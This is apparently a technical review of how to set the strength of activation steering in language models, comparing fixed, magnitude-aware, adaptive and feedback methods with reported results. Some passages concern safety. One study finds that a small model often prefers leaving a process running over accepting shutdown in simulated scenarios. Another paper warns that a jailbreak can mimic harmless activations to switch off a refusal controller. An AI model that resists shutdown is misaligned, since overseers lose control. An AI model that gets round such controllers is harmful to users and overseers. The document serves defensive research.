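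| Method | AlpacaEval win rate, honesty steering | MMLU, honesty steering | MMLU, compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.50 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Fixed | about 0.09 | about 69 | about 75 |
| StTP | about 0.09 | 65.8 | 78.3 |
| StMP | about 0.42 | 78.9 | 82.1 |

StMP did by far the least damage, but in the honesty test it also produced less of the target behaviour, so part of its advantage may come from a weaker effect. A later test on toxicity gives a cleaner comparison, because the three methods had similar benefits and the researchers had not used that behaviour to develop them. A hostile prompt cut Llama's score for non-toxic language from 89 to 20, and the three methods raised it to between 79 and 85. Across all doses, the win rate stayed between 0.44 and 0.51 for StTP and between 0.49 and 0.53 for StMP. For the fixed push, it was 0.37 at α = 1 and fell to 0.06 at α = 3,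 the dose required to raise the non-toxicity score that far.

The loss of capability complicates the study's result in the social game Among Us, where "impostors" must lie to the other players, the crewmates, to win. When Herbster and colleagues steered the impostors towards honesty, the crewmates' win rate rose from 49 per cent to 95 per cent with StTP and 80 per cent with StMP. They attribute the change to honesty rather than poor play, arguing that both methods preserve capability. That argument is stronger for StMP. With StTP, the same honesty vector lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points and made it lose most of its AlpacaEval comparisons, so some of the impostors' extra losses may come from playing badly.

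### Why StTP damaged ordinary answers

The honesty classifier was trained on responses that either admitted or concealed a mistake. A recipe or an answer to a history question does neither, but the classifier still puts it on one side of the boundary. On Llama, the activations of ordinary text lay near or below the boundary, so StTP treated many of these tokens as dishonest and moved them to the distant target.

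StMP used the same boundary and made the same mistakes, but they did less harm because the tokens were close to the boundary. In the worked example, the token at −0.2 receives a push of 3.2 from StTP and only 1.6 from StMP, even at α = 4. On Qwen, StTP's honesty steering changed the MMLU score by only about 0.6 points, although α was again 36. Herbster and colleagues take this as evidence that the problem is where Llama's boundary falls, not StTP itself.

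StMP is safe here only because ordinary text happens to lie close to the boundary. If ordinary text lay far below the boundary, StMP would edit it even more than StTP would. A more general remedy is to fit the boundary so that ordinary text falls on the side that the method leaves unedited, as DSAS does with its control set.

### Raising low projections to a floor

If the boundary and the target are the same number, the jump at the boundary and the overshoot beyond it both disappear. The correction then raises projections below that number to it and leaves the rest unchanged, so the number acts as a floor. StTP does this when s = m, and StMP does it when α = ½. With a floor of 0, the three tokens in the example end at 0, 0 and 2.

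MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention), which Hedström and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses such a floor. The method builds its direction from a classifier that predicts the model's errors, scales the push with the predicted error, and abstains when the prediction falls below a calibrated threshold. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, tested a version based on the difference of means, with the dose

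α = max(0, (λ − v·h)/‖v‖²)

Adding αv raises the dot product v·h to exactly λ. If the dot product is already above λ, the dose is zero. In the toy model, λ = 29 corresponds to a projection of 5.8. The two negative examples receive doses of 0.88 and 0.64, and the positive examples receive none.

*Activation capping*, the method introduced in *The Assistant Axis*, applies the same rule to the assistant-persona direction described earlier. With a unit vector v̂ and a floor τ, it can be written as

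h′ = h + max(0, τ − ρ)v̂

The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to help with harmful requests. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The researchers capped eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, because changing a single layer had little useful effect. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the floor by comparing scores on these same tests, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

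They set the floor at the 25th percentile of all the projections they had sampled, which was close to the average for ordinary assistant responses. The floor must therefore change many ordinary responses too, but it changes each one only by the amount it falls below it. The benchmark results suggest that these small edits do little harm, as expected if the harm from steering grows with the square of the dose.

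A floor measured on one kind of text can be wrong for another. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) measured the default state of Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages as its average activation when answering questions without a system prompt. Only the English average lay above the floor calibrated on English. In the other 30 languages, capping would push ordinary answers towards the English assistant, most strongly in languages with little text on the web. This resembles StTP's failure on Llama, except that capping stops at the floor. Yoo and colleagues did not run capping in these languages, so its effect on answers is unknown.

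The assistant direction also varies between languages. The cosine similarity between a language's own direction and the English one ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, compared with 0.97 for two separate measurements in English. This variation made little difference to behaviour when Yoo and colleagues used fixed steering to push models away from the assistant persona in nine languages. The language's own direction produced harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than the English one. Recalibrating the floor for each language may matter more than finding a new direction.

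### Staying within the normal range

MERA and capping limit each correction, but the corrections repeat at every token and often at many layers. Vogels and colleagues found that MERA often worked well for single answers but sometimes collapsed in longer text. On a refusal test with Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose to 27.5, compared with 5 to 6 for fixed steering, and none of the steered responses showed the target behaviour, although some had shown it before steering. Vogels and colleagues attribute the collapse to strong corrections that accumulate across layers and tokens. A badly placed floor may also have contributed, because they calibrated λ on a spam-detection task.

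Their own method, In-Distribution Steering (IDS), limits where the activation ends up. It measures an activation's distance from the positive examples by the *Mahalanobis distance*, which counts a given displacement as larger in directions where the examples vary little. Because distances are hard to interpret in thousands of dimensions, IDS first reduces the activations to the few directions in which they vary most. It then chooses the largest α that keeps h + αv within the radius, measured from the centre of the positive examples, that contains 95 per cent of them. If no α does this, IDS uses the one that gets closest.

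This prevents activation overshoot along the directions that IDS measures, but it doesn't protect compliant inputs from an unnecessary push. Suppose that positive examples have projections between 1 and 5. IDS uses the largest dose that keeps a token within this range, so tokens at −4, −0.2 and 2 all move to 5. IDS pushes the token at 2 up by 3 even though it was already in the range. IDS skips whole layers where the steering vector separates positive from negative examples poorly, but it has no rule for skipping an input that already complies.

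Vogels and colleagues tested the methods on six models. Their score is based on the change in the share of responses that show the target behaviour. They divide a rise by the share that lacked the behaviour before steering, and a fall by the share that had it. The table averages their results over models and tasks.

| Method | Score, single answers | Score, longer text | Perplexity, longer text |
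|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, α = 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed, α = 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.32 | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| IDS | 0.38 | 0.54 | 4.7 |

IDS gave the strongest average effect with only a small rise in perplexity. But the score measures only net change, so it can hide harm to inputs that already complied. If 60 of 100 responses show the behaviour before steering and 80 do afterwards, the score is 0.5. Steering may have corrected 20 responses and spoiled none, or corrected all 40 that lacked the behaviour and spoiled 20 of the 60 that already showed it.

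The harm is sometimes large enough to show in the net figure. When the task was to answer MMLU questions correctly, IDS and MERA both cut the share of correct answers from Qwen 2.5 7B by about half (scores of −0.49 and −0.51), while fixed steering raised it slightly. In this case, adjusting the push to each activation gave much worse results than a smaller fixed dose.

A stricter version of the idea puts every activation at the same point, whatever its starting projection. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, first remove an activation's existing projection, measured from a neutral reference point, and then add a chosen amount:

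h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here λ is the dose. At a given dose, all three tokens in the example would end up at the same value, including the one that already complied. This would be a poor way to correct behaviour, because it erases differences between inputs that needed no change. Cyberey and colleagues use the method to audit models for bias, where it helps to start every input from the same value. When they changed the stated gender of loan applicants, Llama 3.1 8B's predictions of bad credit differed by less than 1 per cent. When they varied the model's internal representation of gender, they measured a sensitivity of about 5 per cent.

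### Measuring need and familiarity separately

StTP failed on Llama because it used a single number, the projection, to judge both whether a token was dishonest and whether the honesty classifier was relevant to it. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) presents COBRAS, a method that separates these two questions. It rotates activations without changing their length, by an amount that depends on two factors.

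The *alignment coefficient* estimates how much correction the activation needs:

s = 1/(1 + e^(2κ cos θ))

In this formula, θ is the angle between the activation and the difference-of-means direction, and κ sets how sharply the coefficient changes. With κ = 5, the coefficient is 0.88 when cos θ = −0.2 and 0.12 when cos θ = 0.2.

The *support gate* estimates whether the training examples say anything useful about the prompt:

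g = min(1, (1 − r)/(1 − p))

The value r is the share of a reference set of familiar prompts that are closer to the training examples than the current prompt is. The engineer chooses the cut-off p. With p = 0.9, a prompt at r = 0.8 receives the full dose, one at r = 0.95 receives half, and one farther from the training examples than every reference prompt (r = 1) receives none.

The total rotation is T·s·g·θ, where T is the overall dose. The factor θ makes the correction proportional to the remaining angle, as in the distance-based methods. If both prompts are equally familiar, the activation with a cosine of −0.2 moves more than nine times as far as the one with a cosine of 0.2. COBRAS recomputes the direction of each small step from nearby examples, so that the activation moves towards those that show the target behaviour and away from those that do not.

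Dalili and colleagues trained COBRAS on TruthfulQA and scored each answer for both truthfulness and informativeness, since a model can avoid falsehood by saying nothing useful. On Llama 3.1 8B, truthful answers rose from 45 to 83 per cent, while informative ones fell from 98 to 85 per cent. The product of the two scores rose from 43 to 68, the best result among the methods they compared. The drop in informativeness suggests some behavioural overshoot, with the model sometimes avoiding claims altogether instead of only false ones. Removing the alignment coefficient lowered informativeness further.

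With the support gate, accuracy on MMLU and school mathematics stayed close to the unsteered level. Most of this protection seems to come from the gate rather than from how COBRAS computes its direction. Dalili and colleagues added a simpler gate, based on the distance to the nearest unwanted examples, to COBRAS and three other steering methods on Llama. All four then scored close to the unsteered model on both benchmarks, but their combined TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.8 to 4.5 points.

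The support gate protects unfamiliar inputs, whether or not they comply. A question that closely resembles the training data passes the gate even if the model would have answered it truthfully. The question is then protected only by the alignment coefficient, which never reaches zero and is only as reliable as the angle it measures.

### When the projection misleads

All these methods assume that an activation's position along the steering direction shows how strongly the model exhibits the behaviour, and that moving the activation along that direction changes the behaviour accordingly, but either assumption can be false.

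The assistant persona illustrates the first problem. In experiments on activation capping, researchers gave Qwen 3 32B a role, measured the projection of its first response, and then made a harmful request. The model answered harmfully more often when the projection was further from the assistant end, but the correlation was only moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles moved the model about equally far from its default persona, but it gave harmful answers more often as the demon. A floor would correct both roles by about the same amount, even though a user who asked for an angel may have been getting what they wanted.

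Buchan's vector against sycophancy would cause a more serious error, because honest agreement can have as low a projection as flattery. StTP would move both to the disagreeing side. StMP would push hardest on whichever agreement had the lowest projection, even if it affirmed the most firmly held fact. Measuring the distance more carefully would not help, because the target itself is wrong. Nobody appears to have tested these predictions, and Herbster and colleagues list sycophancy as future work.

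The second part of the assumption can fail even when the projection detects the behaviour almost perfectly. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied directions in individual attention heads in three models and for five behaviours, including refusal and wealth-seeking. They found directions, which they call *inverted steering vectors*, that align with positive examples but suppress the behaviour when added. One direction in Qwen 2.5 14B ranked a wealth-seeking example above another example 97 per cent of the time, yet wealth-seeking fell steadily as the dose increased.

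A thermostat's sensor tracks the room's temperature accurately, but warming the sensor makes the room colder because the heating switches off. Some attention heads may likewise register a behaviour as part of a process that restrains it, although this is only a possible explanation. Torop and colleagues did find that adding an inverted vector made later heads respond as if the behaviour were absent. They could tell from the direction of this response whether a vector was inverted or normal for 82 per cent of the 90 vectors they studied, half of which were inverted.

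An inverted vector has the wrong effect on average, not just on some anti-steerable inputs. The inversion is unlikely to be due to chance, because Torop and colleagues selected the vectors on one set of questions and measured them again on another. They also used their test to correct an existing method that steers the heads best at detecting a behaviour. Reversing the sign for heads that appeared inverted improved results in 27 of 30 experiments.

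Inversion would be especially harmful in a magnitude-aware scheme, because the inputs with the lowest projections would receive the largest pushes, all in the wrong direction. Every edited projection would equal the target, so an engineer who checked only the projections would conclude that the correction had worked. Compliant inputs with high projections would be left unchanged, but any that fell below the boundary by mistake would be pushed away from the behaviour they already showed.

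Torop and colleagues studied single attention heads, while the methods above mostly steer the output of whole layers. Herbster and colleagues' directions clearly raised honesty and compassion, so they were not inverted. But other evidence also suggests that detecting a behaviour and controlling it are partly separate. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports experiments on whether models recognise questions they cannot answer. A classifier transferred from one model to another kept 89 to 96 per cent of its above-chance accuracy. A transferred steering vector achieved only 30 to 79 per cent of the target model's own gain in declining to answer when it was uncertain and would have been wrong. A boundary that classifies activations well therefore needs a behavioural test, with small doses in both directions, before an engineer uses it to set the size of a correction.

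## Adaptive schemes: choosing strength by search, prediction or feedback

Magnitude-aware schemes measure a distance inside the model, but the engineer wants to change the model's answer. Two inputs equally far from a boundary can need different doses because the later layers respond differently to each. An *adaptive scheme* chooses the dose for each input or step by predicting it from the input, trying several doses and checking the results, or measuring the remaining error and correcting again.

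### Predicting the dose

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, wanted models to refuse more jailbreaks without also refusing harmless requests. They took harmful requests that a model answered, raised the dose until it refused, and compared the dose with each request's starting position. They measured position along a rejection direction, d_R, which runs from μ, the mean activation of harmful requests that the model answered, to the mean of those it refused:

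x_R = (h − μ)·d_R

The required dose rose almost in a straight line as prompts lay further from refusal, so they fitted λ_R = w_R·x_R + b_R.

Used alone, this rule would also push harmless requests towards refusal, because they lie far from it too. The method therefore takes a second reading, x_H, along a direction d_H that runs from μ to the mean of harmless requests that the model answered. A second line, λ_H = w_H·x_H + b_H, predicts the dose needed to make the model answer a harmless request that it wrongly refuses. The full intervention is

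h′ = h + λ_R·v_R + λ_H·v_H

with upper and lower limits on both coefficients. The vector v_R is d_R itself. The vector v_H is the part of d_H that lies along d_R, rescaled and, if necessary, reversed so that it encourages answering. Within each layer the two pushes therefore lie on one line, and the second mainly offsets the first. The table gives average readings and coefficients for prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered without steering. AutoDAN and GCG are jailbreak methods.

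| Prompts | x_R | λ_R | x_H | λ_H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | −74.8 | 0.22 | −17.4 | 0.03 |
| GCG | −26.4 | 0.08 | −17.0 | 0.01 |
| Everyday requests (AlpacaEval) | −51.0 | 0.09 | 6.0 | 0.22 |
| Safe prompts that sound harmful (XSTest) | −40.7 | 0.08 | 18.4 | 0.32 |

Everyday requests get a slightly larger push towards refusal than GCG attacks do, but the second coefficient protects everyday requests, as the next table confirms. The table gives the average percentage of attacks resisted across seven jailbreak methods, the percentage of safe prompts answered, and the percentage win rate against the unsteered model on everyday requests.

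| Model | Version | Attacks resisted | Safe prompts answered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsteered | 38 | 94 | 50 |
| | AdaSteer | 92 | 98 | 50 |
| | AdaSteer without v_H | 92 | 74 | 46 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Unsteered | 41 | 95 | 50 |
| | AdaSteer | 92 | 91 | 48 |
| | AdaSteer without v_H | 93 | 80 | 36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Unsteered | 30 | 86 | 50 |
| | AdaSteer | 86 | 93 | 48 |
| | AdaSteer without v_H | 92 | 90 | 33 |

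On Llama, a fixed-strength method called Jailbreak Antidote resisted 77 per cent of the attacks, answered 91 per cent of the safe prompts and had a win rate of 46 per cent. Zhao and colleagues tried other settings, but these only traded safety against usefulness, so AdaSteer's advantage on this model does not come from comparison with a badly chosen dose. Qwen is the exception on safe prompts, because AdaSteer answered four percentage points fewer of them than the unsteered model did. Qwen's activations barely separated harmful from harmless prompts along d_H, so the second reading provided little information.

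Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025), in *Guiding Giants*, replaced the straight lines with a small neural network, the *controller*. Its input is the activation of the prompt's last token in each of the last third of the layers, joined into one long vector. Its outputs are an overall strength, s, and a weight between 0 and 1 for each layer, w_l. The activation at layer l becomes

h_l′ = h_l + s·w_l·α·d

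where d is a refusal direction and α is a global dose that the engineer sets. With α = 2, s = 0.9 and w_l = 0.5, the layer receives a push of 0.9. The researchers built d from the model's output vocabulary, subtracting the average vector for phrases such as "Sure" from the average for phrases such as "I apologize".

The training loss is the squared difference between s and a label of 1 for harmful prompts or 0 for harmless ones. With α = 2, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 32 to 93 per cent on ToxicChat, a set of toxic user prompts, and from 12 to 79 per cent on jailbreaks. Its win rate on everyday requests was 49.8 per cent, and its MMLU score fell from 63.0 to 60.8. Doubling α to 4 raised refusals on ToxicChat by only two points but reduced the win rate to 42 per cent. The controller must therefore give some everyday requests a strength above zero, and these errors lower the win rate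 when α is large enough.

This controller's output is continuous, but it is closer to a graded gate than to a predictor of the required dose. Its loss does not measure how much steering a prompt needs or whether the steered model refuses. Llama already refused 91.5 per cent of the harmful requests in the AdvBench set, yet the training rule sets the same target strength for these as for requests the model would answer. AdaSteer's coefficients, by contrast, come from measured doses.

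### Keeping the smallest dose that works

A search avoids the need to predict the dose by testing it. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, applied this idea to simulated scenarios in which a very small model chooses between accepting a shutdown (STOP) and leaving a process running (KEEP). The steering direction is the average gradient of the difference between the two answers' logits, the direction in which a small change to the activation alters that difference fastest. The procedure works as follows:

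1. A classifier estimates whether the prompt concerns a shutdown. Below a probability of 0.45, the model runs unsteered.
2. If the model already prefers STOP, the procedure keeps its answer.
3. Otherwise it tries pushes equal to 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the activation's length, in that order.
4. It accepts the first push that changes the preferred answer to STOP and lowers the probability of KEEP. The two valid answers must also keep a combined probability of at least 0.5, no more than 0.02 below its unsteered value.
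5. If no push passes, the unsteered answer stands.

For an input that already complies, the smallest effective dose is zero, so this rule leaves the input unchanged even when the classifier fires by mistake. In the two-answer model, the dose that brings an input to even odds, −l/m, is negative whenever the input starts above 50 per cent, so the rule applies no push. The rule also limits side effects on the inputs it steers. Where harm grows with the square of the dose, a push of 5 per cent does one-sixteenth as much harm as a push of 20 per cent.

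*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* instead describes a search for a dose that produces a large change in the logits. It samples several doses from a bell curve whose centre depends on the similarity between the prompt and the steering vector. Selecting for a large change favours steering even when the original answer was good.

The smallest dose that changes an input's preferred answer leaves the probability of the right answer barely above 50 per cent, so a model that samples its answers would still give the wrong one almost half the time. An engineer could require 90 per cent instead, but then inputs between 50 and 90 per cent would also count as needing treatment. With m = 1, an input that starts at 80 per cent would receive a dose of 0.81.

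The acceptance check must also detect exaggeration. On the non-compliant input in the business-plan example, the good answer is the most likely one only at doses between 1.09 and 1.15. Praise is most likely below that range, and wholesale rejection above it. A search in steps of 0.5 skips the range, going from 1 to 1.5. If the check tests only whether praise is no longer the most likely answer, the search accepts 1.5, where the model rejects the whole plan 58 per cent of the time. On the compliant version of the input, the same search stops at zero and does no harm.

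Davaripour's results show that a cautious search may accomplish little. The classifier found 72 of the 96 held-out scenarios that involved a shutdown. The model received each scenario twice, with the answers in both orders, and preferred KEEP in 84 of these cases. The search changed its choice in two of them. Both were borderline, since the model already chose STOP when the answers appeared in the other order.

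None of the 192 control cases changed, although the classifier fired on 8 of the 96 control scenarios. This is weak evidence that the search would protect ordinary answers, because the acceptance rule tests for a change from KEEP to STOP and the control tasks have neither answer. Davaripour also notes that a fair baseline would need the same number of attempts, since five tries in a poor direction might change a few answers too.

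### Searching at every token

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, present DIRECTER, a method for making models follow instructions about form, such as avoiding a certain word. In a transformer, each token has a *key*, a vector that helps determine how much attention later tokens pay to it. DIRECTER multiplies the keys of the instruction tokens by 100, which draws attention to the instruction. The dose is the number of layers where it does this, and DIRECTER repeats its search for the dose at each token.

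At each step, the software computes the unsteered probabilities, then steers all the layers and finds the steered model's most likely token. It accepts that token only if its unsteered probability is at least half that of the unsteered model's most likely token. Otherwise, it steers half as many layers, keeping those with the most influence on the rest of the model, and tries again. If the token fails even with only one layer steered, the software uses the unsteered output.

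Suppose the unsteered model gives "The" a probability of 50 per cent, "Verse" 30 per cent and "Love" 2 per cent. The bar is 25 per cent, so steering may change the next token to "Verse" but not to "Love". When the second most likely token is below the bar, no other token can pass, and the software skips the search. This always happens when the most likely token has a probability above two thirds, because the bar is then above one third and every other token is below one third.

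Steering therefore cannot change tokens to which the model assigns high probability, whether they are right or wrong. That suits instructions about form, where the model often has several reasonable ways to continue, but it suits safety less well. If a model assigns 90 per cent probability to "Sure" as the first word of its reply to a harmful request, steering would never change that word under DIRECTER's rule.

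The next table compares DIRECTER on Llama 3.1 8B with two methods that give instruction tokens extra attention at a constant setting. IFEval tests whether answers obey instructions that a program can check. The last two columns come from school mathematics problems with a required format. All figures are percentages.

| Method | IFEval prompts fully obeyed | Correct format | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
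| Unsteered | 73.5 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| PASTA, default setting | 66.7 | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| PASTA, tuned | 76.5 | 98.9 | 62.7 |
| SpotLight, default setting | 59.7 | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| SpotLight, tuned | 76.3 | 95.4 | 78.7 |
| DIRECTER | 78.8 | 99.1 | 86.9 |

IFEval gives the fairest comparison with a well-tuned fixed dose, because Kang and Kim tuned both rival methods on it. DIRECTER's lead there is only 2.3 points, compared with 12 to 19 points over the default settings. The lead is larger in mathematics, where tuned PASTA lost 20 points of accuracy on problems that the model could mostly solve. But PASTA's setting came from IFEval, so this is better evidence that a fixed dose can transfer badly between tasks than of how the best fixed dose for mathematics would perform. DIRECTER's advantage was also uneven across model sizes, and on Qwen 2.5 7B tuned SpotLight scored slightly higher on IFEval (74.9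 against 74.4).

The extra computation depends on how often the search runs. Steering a 32-layer model could take six further passes per token, with 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 layers steered. DIRECTER skips most of these passes, which keeps the increase in time per token to about 20 per cent and the drop in overall throughput to 16 per cent, by Kang and Kim's measurements. AdaSteer needs little more than a few dot products. A search that judged whole answers instead of single tokens would take much more computation, because each dose would require generating and grading another complete answer.

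### Feedback: proportional, integral and derivative terms

A feedback controller repeatedly compares a measurement with a desired value, the *setpoint*, and bases its next correction on the difference, the *error*. Cruise control in a car does this with speed. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, adapted the standard design from engineering, the PID controller, and let the layers of the model play the part of time. At layer k, the correction is

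u(k) = K_p·r(k) + K_i·Σ r(j) + K_d·(r(k) − r(k−1))

where r(k) is the error at that layer and the sum runs over all earlier layers j. The *proportional* term responds to the current error, the *integral* term to the accumulated past error, and the *derivative* term to the change since the previous layer. The constants K_p, K_i and K_d, called gains, set the strength of each.

A one-dimensional example shows why the proportional term is not enough. Suppose an activation starts 4 units short of its setpoint, and each layer's processing moves it another unit away. If the correction is u, an error of r becomes r − u + 1 at the next layer. The table compares a proportional controller (K_p = 0.5) with one that also has an integral term (K_i = 0.25). A negative error means the activation is past the setpoint.

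| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional only | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.13 | 2.06 | 2.03 | 2.02 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| With integral term | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.13 | −1.69 | −1.69 | −1.27 | −0.63 | 0 |

The proportional controller settles at a *steady-state error* of 2, where the correction of 0.5 × 2 exactly offsets the drift of 1. A smaller error would produce too weak a correction to offset the drift. The integral term keeps growing as long as the activation falls short, so the controller cannot settle at 2. But when the error reaches zero at layer 3, the accumulated error is 8.5 and the correction is still 2.1, more than twice the drift, so the activation overshoots by up to 1.69. It then falls short by up to 0.71 before the error gradually settles at zero.

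The derivative term is meant to damp these swings by weakening the correction while the error is falling fast. Nguyen and colleagues saw all three patterns in a randomly initialised network with 150 layers and in Qwen 2.5 3B, where the derivative term clearly reduced the overshoot. The reduction is not always large; in the example above, K_d = 0.25 lowers the largest overshoot only from 1.69 to 1.63.

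Overshoot in this sense means that a measured signal passes its setpoint, usually before settling there. Behavioural overshoot concerns the answer, and it can be worst when the control error is zero. If the setpoint is the average activation for disagreement, as it would be with Buchan's examples, a perfect controller would move the activation for an honest agreement exactly to that point and hold it there. A weaker controller with some steady-state error would at least leave it short of disagreement. Conversely, a signal that passes its setpoint in the middle layers and returns before the last layer may not harm the answer.

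### Averages or individual inputs

PID Steering measures its error as the difference between the mean activation of a set of target examples and that of a set of source examples, so the error does not depend on the input being answered. The sequential version steers the source examples at one layer before measuring the error at the next, so the controller responds to its own earlier corrections. It does this only once, while building the vectors. The finished vectors are the same for every input, so PID Steering is a fixed-strength intervention at run time and does not protect inputs that already comply.

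PID steering can still produce better vectors. The closest comparison is with the same layer-by-layer method without the integral and derivative terms. In a toxicity test, a classifier judged 5.8 per cent of outputs toxic for unsteered Llama 3 8B, 1.2 per cent with the simpler method and 0.7 per cent with PID. For Gemma 2 2B the figures were 4.2, 0.7 and 0.5 per cent. The reported spread over ten runs was 0.4 to 0.5 points for Llama and 0.2 for Gemma, about as large as the differences between the two methods. In a separate test of stopping models from refusing, PID beat an ordinary difference of means by 1.6 to 5.8 points on five models. The integral term also adds past errors to the steering vector, so part of the gain may come from a larger total dose. Scaling the simpler method's vectors up to the same size would test this more directly.

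Eshraghi and colleagues developed a controller that responds to the individual answer as the model writes it. Their method, CLABS, applies a fixed push to some tokens and adjusts the probability of doing so. The error e_t is the setpoint minus the token's projection, in standard deviations, and ē_t is a running average of recent errors:

ē_t = (1 − β)·ē_{t−1} + β·e_t

p_t = p₀ + κ_p·e_t + κ_i·ē_t

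The method clips p_t to the range from 0 to 1 and chooses the base rate p₀ so that it steers a set share of tokens on average. Because old errors fade from the average, the integral term shrinks the steady-state error without removing it. In the paper's linear model, that error is proportional to 1/(1 − φ + g(κ_p + κ_i)), where φ is how strongly one token's alignment carries over to the next and g is the effect of a push. With φ = 0.5, g = 1 and κ_p = 0.3, raising κ_i from 0 to 0.3 cuts the error by 27 per cent.

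CLABS produced larger changes in behaviour than other methods that steered the same share of tokens, especially when that share was small. But it still steers at the base rate p₀ when a text is exactly at the setpoint. The memory can also prolong a correction after it is no longer needed. If β is 0.2 and the error drops to 0 after a long run at 1, ē is still 0.33 five tokens later, which raises the chance of steering tokens that already comply.

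All of these controllers measure activations, but a robot's behaviour can be measured directly. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a controller for models that turn images and instructions into movements. At each moment, the controller compares a quantity such as the robot's height or speed with the desired value. Constant steering often made these robots worse at completing their tasks. No sensor measures a chatbot's honesty, so a controller for honesty must rely on an internal signal or a judge.

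### When a fixed dose does as well

Continuous feedback adds little if the dose an input needs can be estimated at the start. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) reports a test with diffusion language models, which write by revising a whole passage over many steps. A proportional-integral controller adjusted the dose at every step. In one model, LLaDA-8B, the controller's first setting predicted 71 per cent of the variance in its later settings, so a dose chosen once per input could have captured most of the adjustment. In another, Dream, the controller reached its upper limit and stayed there, so it became a fixed-strength intervention at the maximum dose.

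The duration of steering may matter more than fine control of its strength. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered models for only a short span starting at the last token of the prompt, and sometimes for that token alone. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and did less damage to general ability. The results were competitive with two methods that adjust the strength, and better in some settings. Brief steering still affects inputs that do not need it, but it is not applied to every later token.

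Adaptation helps more when the need for correction arises midway through an answer. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (Li, Guruprasad and colleagues, 2026) monitored selected attention heads during reasoning and corrected them only when their outputs drifted towards the pattern of wrong solutions by more than a threshold set on correct ones. The table gives the percentage of problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved. The two fixed methods pushed towards correct solutions throughout.

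| Method | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 47.8 | 86.0 | 56.2 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 49.8 | 85.5 | 54.8 |
| Angular Steering | 50.6 | 85.7 | 54.6 |
| Corrections above a threshold | 53.0 | 86.7 | 57.4 |

Both fixed methods raised scores on the hardest mathematics test but slightly lowered them on the other two tests, while the selective corrections raised all three. The selective corrections gained less than a point on school mathematics, as one would expect, since the model was already right 86 per cent of the time and few answers needed correcting.

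### How adaptation fails

Every adaptive scheme regulates a proxy for the behaviour, and a jailbreak can exploit the difference between the two. Hegazy and colleagues warn that an attacker could write a harmful prompt whose activations resemble those of a harmless one, so that the controller predicts a strength near zero and switches off the protection. A minimum-step search that checks only the first token has a similar weakness, because a model can begin with a refusal and then answer.

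The training data can also leave out the inputs that most need protection. AdaSteer fits its two lines to the model's mistakes: harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. The predicted doses for harmless requests that the model already answers are therefore extrapolated, although Zhao and colleagues later adjusted the lines on a broader validation set. The safe prompts lost on Qwen show that such extrapolation can fail. One remedy would be to include already-compliant inputs in the fit, with a required dose of zero.

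The effects of some interventions change too abruptly with strength for any controller to regulate. Kang and Kim first considered adjusting the number by which DIRECTER multiplies the keys. But the share of tokens that steering changed levelled off at a multiplier of about 100, and accuracy was much the same at 10 as at 100,000, so the multiplier mostly turned steering on or off rather than setting its strength. They varied the number of layers instead, which gave intermediate doses. The business-plan example has a milder form of the same problem, since its good answer leads only within a range of 0.06. When a dose-response curve is that steep, a small error in the predicted dose or one coarse search step is enough to replace one mistake with the opposite one.

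## Prompts and training objectives applied to every input

A system prompt applies to every conversation, and training changes the weights that process every input. Both can therefore worsen answers that were already right, just as a fixed steering vector can, even though neither edits activations directly.

### Asking a model to reconsider

When a prompt instructs a model to check its work, the target behaviour is a correct final answer, so any question the model first answered correctly is a compliant input. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models four-option questions and replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could write a reply of limited length before making its final choice. Lee determined that choice from the probabilities of the four letters. The table converts Lee's percentages into numbers of questions, and ARC is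 a test of school science.

| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 96 | 55 of 658 | 42 of 342 | −13 |
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 90 of 660 | 147 of 340 | +57 |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 96 | 91 of 702 | 65 of 298 | −26 |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 89 of 705 | 127 of 295 | +38 |
| OLMo 2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 49 of 383 | 43 of 117 | −6 |

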